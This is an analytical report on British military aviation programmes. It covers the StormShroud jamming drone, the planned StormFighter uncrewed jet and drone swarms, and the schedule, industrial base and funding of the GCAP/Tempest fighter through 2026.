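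The RAF took a year to go from approving the requirement for StormShroud to delivery, according to the Royal Air Force's *StormShroud arrival marks the future of UK Air Combat Power*. That is fast for military procurement, but the squadron that received the drones had progressed much more slowly. The RAF re-formed 216 Squadron as a drone unit in 2020, and by 2024 the squadron had still not completed any drone tests, according to The Aviationist's *UK Reveals StormShroud Electronic Warfare Drone* (2025).

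It is more doubtful whether StormShroud was "usable" in April 2025. According to the Royal Air Force's *StormShroud Takes Flight*, the squadron first flew it in service that June and flew several together in an exercise in December. In June 2026, more than a year after ministers had announced that the drones were in operation, the government promised in *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces* to bring StormShroud "into service this year". Both statements can be true only if the 2025 milestone was early and limited. Knighton got the delivery date nearly right, but he had forecast an aircraft that the RAF could use in operations.

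StormShroud combines the Tekever AR3, a small Portuguese-British drone, with Leonardo's BriteStorm jammer. The drone weighs at most 25 kilograms and has a wingspan of 3.5 metres. According to Shephard Media's *StormShroud enters service with UK RAF to suppress enemy air defences*, the jammer uses digital radio frequency memory, which records a radar's pulses and sends back altered copies. A copy delayed by ten millionths of a second, for example, can create a false target 1.5 kilometres behind the drone.

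StormShroud cruises at 46 knots, about 85 kilometres an hour, so it can't keep pace with the fighters that ministers say it flies "alongside". It needs 70 minutes to cover 100 kilometres, which a jet can cover in seven. Its operators have to launch it by catapult long before the jets arrive, and the RAF trains them to work in small teams in high-threat areas. The drone may make a raid safer for the pilots, but it moves some of the danger to the operators on the ground.

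StormShroud is also less autonomous than the term ACP suggests. The RAF's strategy distinguishes an automated system, which follows set rules to a predictable result, from an autonomous one, which decides for itself how to reach a goal. BriteStorm detects radar threats and chooses a response to them, but a set of rules could do that. FlightGlobal reported that StormShroud would be able to fly in autonomous swarms with the help of AI. In 2026, however, the RAF wrote that work had only "begun in developing the advanced autonomy that makes these capabilities truly game-changing".

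### StormFighter and the swarms

The RAF's next uncrewed aircraft is much bigger. The UK government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) set aside £300 million to develop autonomous jets that could fly from land bases or aircraft carriers. Knighton told MPs in 2024 that the United States was putting $5.8 billion into its own programme. In July 2026 the minister Luke Pollard named the British aircraft StormFighter. He said in *Minister for Defence Readiness and Industry Luke Pollard MP keynote speech* that it will be both "guardian angel" and "attack dog" to the Typhoon, F-35 and Tempest. He rejected calls to replace crewed aircraft entirely, arguing that Britain's NATO role and global interests require combat jets.

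Wes Streeting, who had just become Defence Secretary, was more specific at the Farnborough air show a few days later. In *Defence Secretary Wes Streeting MP, keynote speech at AGF Defence Summit*, he said StormFighters would scout, carry missiles and confuse the enemy, flying "five at a time and 500 miles ahead of the Typhoon pilots controlling them". Each would cost a fifth as much as a Typhoon. If so, a Typhoon with five StormFighters would cost as much as two Typhoons. The five might still be a better purchase than a second Typhoon, because they can be in five places at once and carry no crew, but at that price they are far from disposable.

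At the end of June the government expected a demonstrator to fly "by at least 2030". Three weeks later Streeting hoped to fly one in 2027 and to have StormFighter operational by the end of the decade. Smyth, the head of the RAF, also wanted to field an operational aircraft before 2030, according to Aviation Week's *RAF Boss Speeds CCA Plan, Details Combat Fleet Ambition*.

That would match the RAF's 2024 strategy, which called for tier 2 aircraft to be a critical part of the combat force by 2030. StormFighter is still a much harder task than StormShroud, because it needs a new jet and software that can be trusted with missiles. For StormShroud, the RAF put a new jammer on a drone that had already flown thousands of hours for Ukraine. The RAF is also choosing a bigger aircraft after only about a year of flying the small one, from which it was supposed to learn what a bigger one should cost.

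Knighton has since taken up a different way of adding numbers, using AI drone swarms that coordinate to carry out a shared task. Swarms are the fourth assignment of the Rapid AI Delivery Task Force (Task Force RAID), which he announced in his June 2026 speech on AI and which reports directly to him. Knighton said existing forces could not produce enough scale against opponents who use AI, and called for a "non-linear approach to building mass". He did not explain the phrase, but one plausible meaning is that the number of drones could grow faster than the number of people needed to operate them. If one person can supervise 20 drones, 100 drones need five people instead of the 100 they would need with one operator each.

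Knighton suggested that, of the task force's four assignments, only the swarms were especially difficult technically. He also admitted that the task force might not complete all four in the following months. The Defence Investment Plan gives it £200 million to share with another programme, Project FRONTIER. Knighton did not connect the swarms to StormFighter or GCAP, and the work covers all the armed forces.

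### Where the tiers strain

StormShroud's price puts it in tier 1. Janes places it at the upper end of that tier, and Molinelli (2025), in *Expendable EW drones delivered to the Royal Air Force*, calls it fully expendable. But it has a parachute and an airbag for landing, and Leonardo advertises that crews can quickly reprogram the jammer between missions. The RAF would prefer to recover it, so in use it is more like a tier 2 aircraft.

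StormFighter is harder to place. Its role and target date fit tier 2, but the RAF's strategy justifies accepting losses partly on the ground that ACPs cost an order of magnitude less than crewed aircraft, or about a tenth as much, and StormFighter is to cost a fifth. Its tier could also depend on the size of the fleet, because the strategy puts an aircraft in tier 3 if its loss would significantly affect how the RAF fights. Losing one StormFighter out of 100 would not do that, but losing one out of ten might.

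An uncrewed Tempest would clearly be tier 3. The strategy puts an "uncrewed core platform" at the top of that tier, and Knighton agreed with Drax that the RAF would want a Tempest to return from its missions. Removing the pilot would spare a life if the aircraft were lost, but it would not provide the large numbers of cheap aircraft that Knighton wants at the low end of his mix.

### Cost, data links and workload

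Knighton partly concedes the objection that uncrewed aircraft will become more expensive. A drone that must survive near modern air defences needs stealth, better sensors and more speed, each of which raises its price until commanders become reluctant to risk it. The RAF's strategy describes the same problem with crewed aircraft, where every improvement makes the service less willing to lose one. In the example above, a StormFighter at a fifth of the jet's price would cost £20 million. The £4 million saved on each mission would pay for the loss of one StormFighter every five missions.

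Supporters can reply that the purchase price is only part of the cost. Air forces fly crewed jets constantly to keep pilots in practice, whereas the strategy suggests that crews might do all their ACP training in simulators and keep the aircraft in storage. This is a good argument for StormFighter if the RAF leaves it in storage, but the RAF will have to fly some of the aircraft regularly to learn how to use them.

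At 500 miles, or about 800 kilometres, the curve of the Earth begins to block a direct radio data link. Two aircraft at 12,000 metres can just reach each other at that range, but if the StormFighter descends to 1,000 metres, the limit falls to about 580 kilometres. Beyond that, a satellite or another aircraft would have to relay the signal. An enemy jammer would also be much closer to the StormFighter than the Typhoon is. At a tenth of the Typhoon's distance, a jammer of equal power delivers a signal 100 times as strong, although directional aerials can offset some of this.

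The RAF's strategy calls for ACPs that can carry out assigned tasks without continuous human control and keep working when communications fail. This may be enough for a drone like StormShroud, which can keep jamming after it loses contact and is unlikely to do serious harm. But Britain insists on human accountability for lethal force, so the commanders of a StormFighter armed with missiles would have to decide in advance what it may attack when it is out of contact, or forbid it to fire.

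More autonomy would also reduce the pilot's workload. A Typhoon normally has one seat, and its pilot already must fly, watch the fused picture and fight. If each of five StormFighters needed a ten-second decision every two minutes, they would together take up about 40% of the pilot's time. If each needed a decision only every ten minutes, the share would fall to about 8%, but the software would be making many more choices alone.

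Another option in the strategy is for remote operators to supervise several aircraft each. They could work from the ground or a larger aircraft, so the fighter pilot would give only broad instructions. StormShroud already works somewhat like this, since 216 Squadron operates it and liaises with the fighter squadrons. But operators farther from the fight need longer communication links, which again raises the problem of jamming. The RAF did not fly several StormShrouds together in an exercise until December 2025, so it has had little time to find out how many aircraft one person can handle.

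## The 2035 date, industry and money

The RAF can learn to use drones at its own pace, but it shares the 2035 deadline for the crewed fighter with Italy and Japan. An in-service date is when an air force can use its first few aircraft, and the rest of the fleet follows over several years.

### What depends on the date

Britain has planned to retire the Typhoon around 2040, only five years after the new fighter is due. The RAF took about 16 years to receive its 160 Typhoons, or about ten a year. At that rate, it would have only about 50 of the new fighters by 2040, even if the first came on time. The government has since allowed for a longer overlap. The Defence Investment Plan includes more than £1.1 billion to upgrade the Typhoon and keep it flying into the 2040s, according to the UK government's *Over £4 billion invested in next-generation fighter jet with new international contract* (July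 2026). The RAF would probably need those aircraft anyway, but keeping them also makes a delay easier for Britain to manage.

A delay might leave Japan short of fighters, whereas Britain could cover the gap with old Typhoons. The procurement minister, James Cartlidge, told the House of Commons Defence Committee in February 2024 that Japan's F-2 fighters were due to leave service. Berthon said at the same hearing that Japan's insistence on speed had helped make speed the top priority.

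Knighton has described the date in different ways. He told the MPs that the partners were concentrating on delivery "by 2035", but in his November 2024 lecture he expected GCAP "later in the next decade", which would fit 2037 as well as 2035. The difference is poor evidence that he foresaw a delay, because in the lecture he was explaining how long the RAF's present aircraft would have to last. The wording of the government's July 2026 announcement also varies, with the fighter due to enter service "in 2035" in one place and "from 2035" in another.

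### Lessons from the Typhoon

The Typhoon entered RAF service in 2003, about four and a half years late. At the 2024 hearing Mark Francois, an MP, asked how GCAP would avoid the squabbles over work that had delayed the Typhoon. Berthon put much of the blame on how the four Typhoon countries had organised themselves. They had a joint agency, NETMA, and a joint company, Eurofighter GmbH, but the governments and their national manufacturers kept the important powers. The joint bodies had to reconcile four views "pulling in different directions", and no single company had final authority over the design.

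GCAP's partners have tried to centralise those powers. GIGO acts as a single customer for the three governments, and Edgewing as a single designer for their companies. Berthon said the lead company would be the design authority, the body that answers for the whole design and rules on changes to it. If one country wants to move an aerial to make room for a weapon that only it will carry, Edgewing can work out how this would affect the aircraft's weight, stealth and schedule, and GIGO can accept or refuse the change for all three. Under the Typhoon arrangement, each country could turn such a request into a negotiation.

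The three governments still have to let GIGO say no to them. Berthon acknowledged this when he said the nations must trust the organisation they were setting up. Each government also still pays separately, so any of them can slow the work by withholding money, whatever formal powers GIGO has.

GCAP also divides the work differently. The Typhoon countries fixed their shares early on for the aircraft's entire life, which Berthon called "a very inflexible model". GCAP's partners are dividing only design and development at first, and will settle testing and manufacture later. In February 2024 Berthon judged that they were about 70% of the way through the first negotiation. Dividing the work in stages should help them give each job to whoever does it best, but it also postpones the harder argument, over manufacture. Factories employ far more people than design offices, and each government will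 have spent billions by the time it learns what work its own factories will get. Edgewing plans one engineering site in each country, West reported, which suggests that national balance still matters a good deal.

Berthon said the partners had ranked time above cost and performance, and could add performance in stages. An early Tempest might therefore enter service with fewer weapons or simpler software than its pilots will eventually want. That is a reasonable way to protect the 2035 date, but a government under pressure could also meet it nominally by declaring a handful of limited fighters ready, much as the RAF did with its first StormShroud drones.

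Knighton also favours speed. At the DSEI arms fair in September 2025, he asked industry to put speed ahead of perfection and to invest. In January 2026, he told the House of Commons Defence Committee that under the ministry's new model the armed forces would stop working towards "precise requirements 20 years in the future" and instead ask what industry could deliver this year and next. GCAP, with its requirements agreed 11 years ahead, is close to the old approach he described, but he did not discuss whether it should be an exception.

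### The timetable so far

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | Britain, Italy and Japan launch GCAP |
| December 2023 | The three governments sign the treaty to create GIGO |
| June 2025 | BAE Systems, Leonardo and Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement Company launch Edgewing |
| April 2026 | Edgewing receives a three-month contract worth £686 million |
| July 2026 | Edgewing receives an 18-month contract worth £4.6 billion |
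| 2027 | BAE Systems' piloted demonstrator is due to fly |
| 2030 | A prototype of the fighter is due |
| 2035 | The fighter is due in service |

When Berthon started his job, colleagues told him that a treaty would take three to five years, but the governments signed one in a year. Berthon told MPs in February 2024 that a joint development phase would begin at some point in 2025, but the partners did not sign the main contract until July 2026. According to Kington (2026), in *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*, part of that contract pays for completing the concept and assessment phase, which comes before full development. The programme is at least six months behind Berthon's plan, but the partners have not moved the final date.

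The next public test is the demonstrator, which the government promised in 2022 would fly within five years. Aviation Week's *BAE Combat Air Demonstrator Progresses Critical GCAP De-Risk Efforts* describes the work as having reached the "business end". Berthon stressed that the aircraft shares some characteristics with the fighter but is not a prototype of it. A successful flight would show that British engineers can still design and build a fast jet, but it would be weaker evidence that the three countries can do so together.

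The last five years look the tightest. The first Typhoon prototype flew in 1994, nine years before the aircraft entered RAF service. The F-35B took seven years, from 2008 to 2015. If a GCAP prototype flies in 2030, the partners will have five years to test it, fix faults, certify it and train the first squadron. Cartlidge argued that digital design and new manufacturing methods justified more ambition than earlier programmes had shown. These methods should reduce the number of unexpected problems in flight testing, but the F-35's engineers also had advanced computer modelling and still needed seven years.

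### Skills and jobs

Knighton told the MPs that he and his colleagues set up the programme in 2014 partly because Britain's ability to design a combat aircraft was "dying". The government committed money in 2015, chiefly to develop technology, and this also gave engineers something to work on. By February 2024, he said, 3,000 people were working on the UK's Future Combat Air System who had not been doing so ten years earlier. Many had come straight from college or university. The design work had yet to peak, and he thought the biggest challenge would be "getting enough people into the programme with the right skills".

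Berthon was more relaxed. He admitted that some people had doubted whether industry could rebuild its skills in time, but said the main companies had ten applicants for every job and apprenticeship. That shows the work is attractive, but it doesn't produce senior engineers, who need to have taken an aircraft through design, test and failure at least once. A graduate who joined in 2015 will have 20 years' experience by 2035 if the work continues without a break and the graduate stays.

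A company that loses a design team during a funding gap cannot rehire it two years later, because its members will have gone to other firms or countries. Knighton's industrial argument therefore mostly supports steady funding for some demanding aircraft programme at all times, and does little to show that the programme should be this fighter. An uncrewed aircraft could serve the same purpose, though with fewer jobs, as Bronk told the Lords.

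The UK government now says that the national programme helps support 4,500 jobs and has a supply chain of about 600 organisations. Berthon spoke of more than 300 companies in 2024. The workforce appears to be growing, although the 4,500 may include people whom Knighton left out of his 3,000. The programme is an expensive way to create jobs. Britain plans to spend an average of £2.15 billion a year on it until about 2030, or nearly £480,000 a year for each job supported. That figure is crude, because much of the money pays for materials, testing and equipment, but it is high enough that ministers need a better justification than the number of jobs, such as Knighton's point about rare skills.

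Knighton's call for companies to invest also depends on the government. Cartlidge said industry had put in £600 million by February 2024, compared with £2 billion from the ministry. In January 2026 Knighton conceded that the ministry had spent decades trying to drive down costs and push risk onto its suppliers, who had tried to protect themselves. Such suppliers will be slow to spend their own money until they can see an order, and for the first half of 2026 GCAP's companies did not know what work they would have after June.

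### Following the money

The £2 billion had already been spent. Cartlidge told the MPs that the government had committed a further £12 billion, but reminded them that no Parliament can bind its successor. Gavin Robinson noted that Labour supported the programme but would not promise the money until it had seen the accounts. Labour won the election that July and left the decision to a defence review, then to a Defence Investment Plan that was due in autumn 2025 but did not appear.

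The plan was still unfinished when Knighton appeared before the Defence Committee in January 2026. Derek Twigg, an MP, pressed him on whether the budget could pay for everything already in the defence programme and everything the review had added. Knighton said "the answer is no." He confirmed that reducing, changing and delaying programmes were all under consideration. When Twigg said this meant cuts, Knighton objected that ministers could also lower their ambitions or introduce new projects more slowly. He called reports of a £28 billion shortfall speculation and refused to give a number.

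Knighton did not mention GCAP or Tempest in more than two hours of evidence, and the MPs did not ask him about either. When Jesse Norman asked whether the ministry might have to cut a whole type of equipment, he spoke of "a whole range of choices" and named no candidate. His evidence shows that money was short across defence and does not suggest that the fighter was exempt, but it also does not show that anyone proposed cutting it.

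Knighton helped start GCAP, and as head of the RAF he could argue for the fighter and leave others to find the money. He is now Chief of the Defence Staff, responsible for a single plan covering all the services and for advising ministers on priorities, so he has to weigh GCAP against ships, soldiers and nuclear submarines. Calvin Bailey, another MP, told him that the National Audit Office had criticised the RAF and Royal Navy for including programmes they could not afford in the 2023 equipment plan. Knighton did not accept that the services had different cultures, but he agreed that the navy and air force would have to delay some things or buy fewer.

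By the spring the delay was affecting the partners. In April they gave Edgewing the £686 million contract to keep work going for three months while Britain looked for long-term money. In June Knighton warned of cuts, and the Defence Secretary resigned over the government's spending plans. Francis Tusa, editor of Defence Analysis, said in *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow* (Kington, 2026) that the Italians were irritated and the Japanese "even more so". He had heard that Japan's prime minister threatened to cancel a visit to Britain and go to France instead. That account is second-hand, but it fits the outcome Tusa described, in which the visit went ahead and Keir Starmer, then prime minister, signed a commitment to find the funds.

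The Defence Investment Plan came out on 30 June, the day the short contract expired. It gave GCAP £8.6 billion over four years, above the £6 billion that Tusa had expected. If Cartlidge's £12 billion was spread over the usual ten years of an equipment plan, the new money raises the yearly rate from £1.2 billion to £2.15 billion. Some of that increase may reflect the programme's move from studies to design, which is more expensive.

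Three days later the partners signed the £4.6 billion contract. It pays Edgewing about £256 million a month, only 12% more than the short contract did, so the total is larger mainly because the contract runs longer. If the three countries pay equal shares, Britain's comes to about £1 billion a year, half of what it plans to spend. The other half could fund national work and later contracts, including the one the partners will need when this one ends around the beginning of 2028.

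Shephard's *GCAP remains bright spot in UK rearmament efforts as international prospects widen* calls the funding secure "for now", which seems right. According to Tusa, the ministry had wanted £28 billion for the whole plan and received £15 billion, of which the government still had to find £4.7 billion in the year's budget. The ministry must also save £10.7 billion. GCAP is protected from the first round of savings, but its four years of funding end around 2030, when testing will be increasing and production will soon have to be paid for.

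Some of the cost also lies outside the programme. Knighton told MPs in 2024 that the Hawk, the jet RAF fighter pilots train in, would not be good enough to prepare them for GCAP and was due to retire in 2040. The defence budget then had no money to replace it. He suggested that a new trainer might also replace the fighter on some practice flights, which would be cheaper and reveal less about the fighter's tactics and radio emissions.

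### The committee's warning and TSR-2

The Defence Committee anticipated much of this in its January 2025 report, which pointed to the Typhoon's rising costs and repeated delays and argued that GCAP would have to do better than earlier joint projects. The committee wanted the programme to keep to the 2035 date, watch costs constantly, and have a delivery organisation that could work without interference from the three governments. Ministers have kept to the date since then, but they took almost 18 months to settle the funding, and in that time Britain became the main source of interference.

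TSR-2, an advanced British strike aircraft, first flew in September 1964. A new Labour government cancelled it the following April because of its cost. The government planned to buy the American F-111 instead, but later cancelled that order too. TSR-2 is a warning against treating a first flight as a guarantee that a programme will continue.

GCAP is harder to cancel than TSR-2, a purely British project that ministers could end without letting down a foreign partner. Leaving GCAP would damage relations with Italy and Japan, and the pressure from Tokyo in June 2026 suggests that this matters to a prime minister. Partners protect a programme less well from slow decline than from cancellation. A government can stay in, pay late and order fewer aircraft, as several did with the Typhoon, and each of these raises the price for the other partners.

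### More partners

New members could share the cost, but Canada pays nothing for its observer status, as Duggan (2026) reported in *Canada pays no entry fee as observer in next-generation jet fighter program*. Dominguez (2026), in *Canada becomes first observer to British-Italian-Japanese GCAP fighter project*, links the move to Ottawa's wish for wider ties amid tensions with Washington. Canada's involvement is valuable to the programme because it may lead to an order.

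Germany would be a much bigger addition. After Germany's joint fighter project with France collapsed, Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, offered Chancellor Friedrich Merz cooperation in October (*Burnham offers Merz cooperation on fighter jet development*, 2026). Two weeks later, Linnemann's *Schweden oder Briten* (2026) described a German defence ministry paper that reportedly favoured building a fighter with Sweden and Spain instead. The British and German defence ministries were still discussing GCAP in November (*U.K., German Defense Chiefs Discuss Japan-Linked Fighter Project*, 2026), and Shephard's *November crewed air roundup* lists Germany as exploring membership late that month. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, expects a decision by the end of March 2027, according to aero.de (*Pistorius*, 2026).

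Cartlidge told MPs in 2024 that all three members would have to approve any newcomer, and that none of them wanted a change that put 2035 at risk. Marco Zoff, Edgewing's chief executive, insists in Aviation Week's *GCAP Program Faces ‘Trade-Offs’ If More Partner Nations Enter* that more industrial partners could join without undue delay. This is most plausible if a new country accepts the existing design and takes on manufacturing work. Germany has a large aircraft industry, and Pistorius wants it to have a role. A German request for a share of the design would reopen the negotiation that Berthon's team had spent years trying to finish.

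Export sales could lower the price without giving another country a say in the design, and Berthon said the partners had planned for them from the start. GIGO can manage and support exports, but each country controls the transfer of its own military technology, so one partner could still hold up another's sale, as had happened with the Typhoon. Japan, which had almost no experience of arms exports, had by then relaxed its rules to allow GCAP sales.
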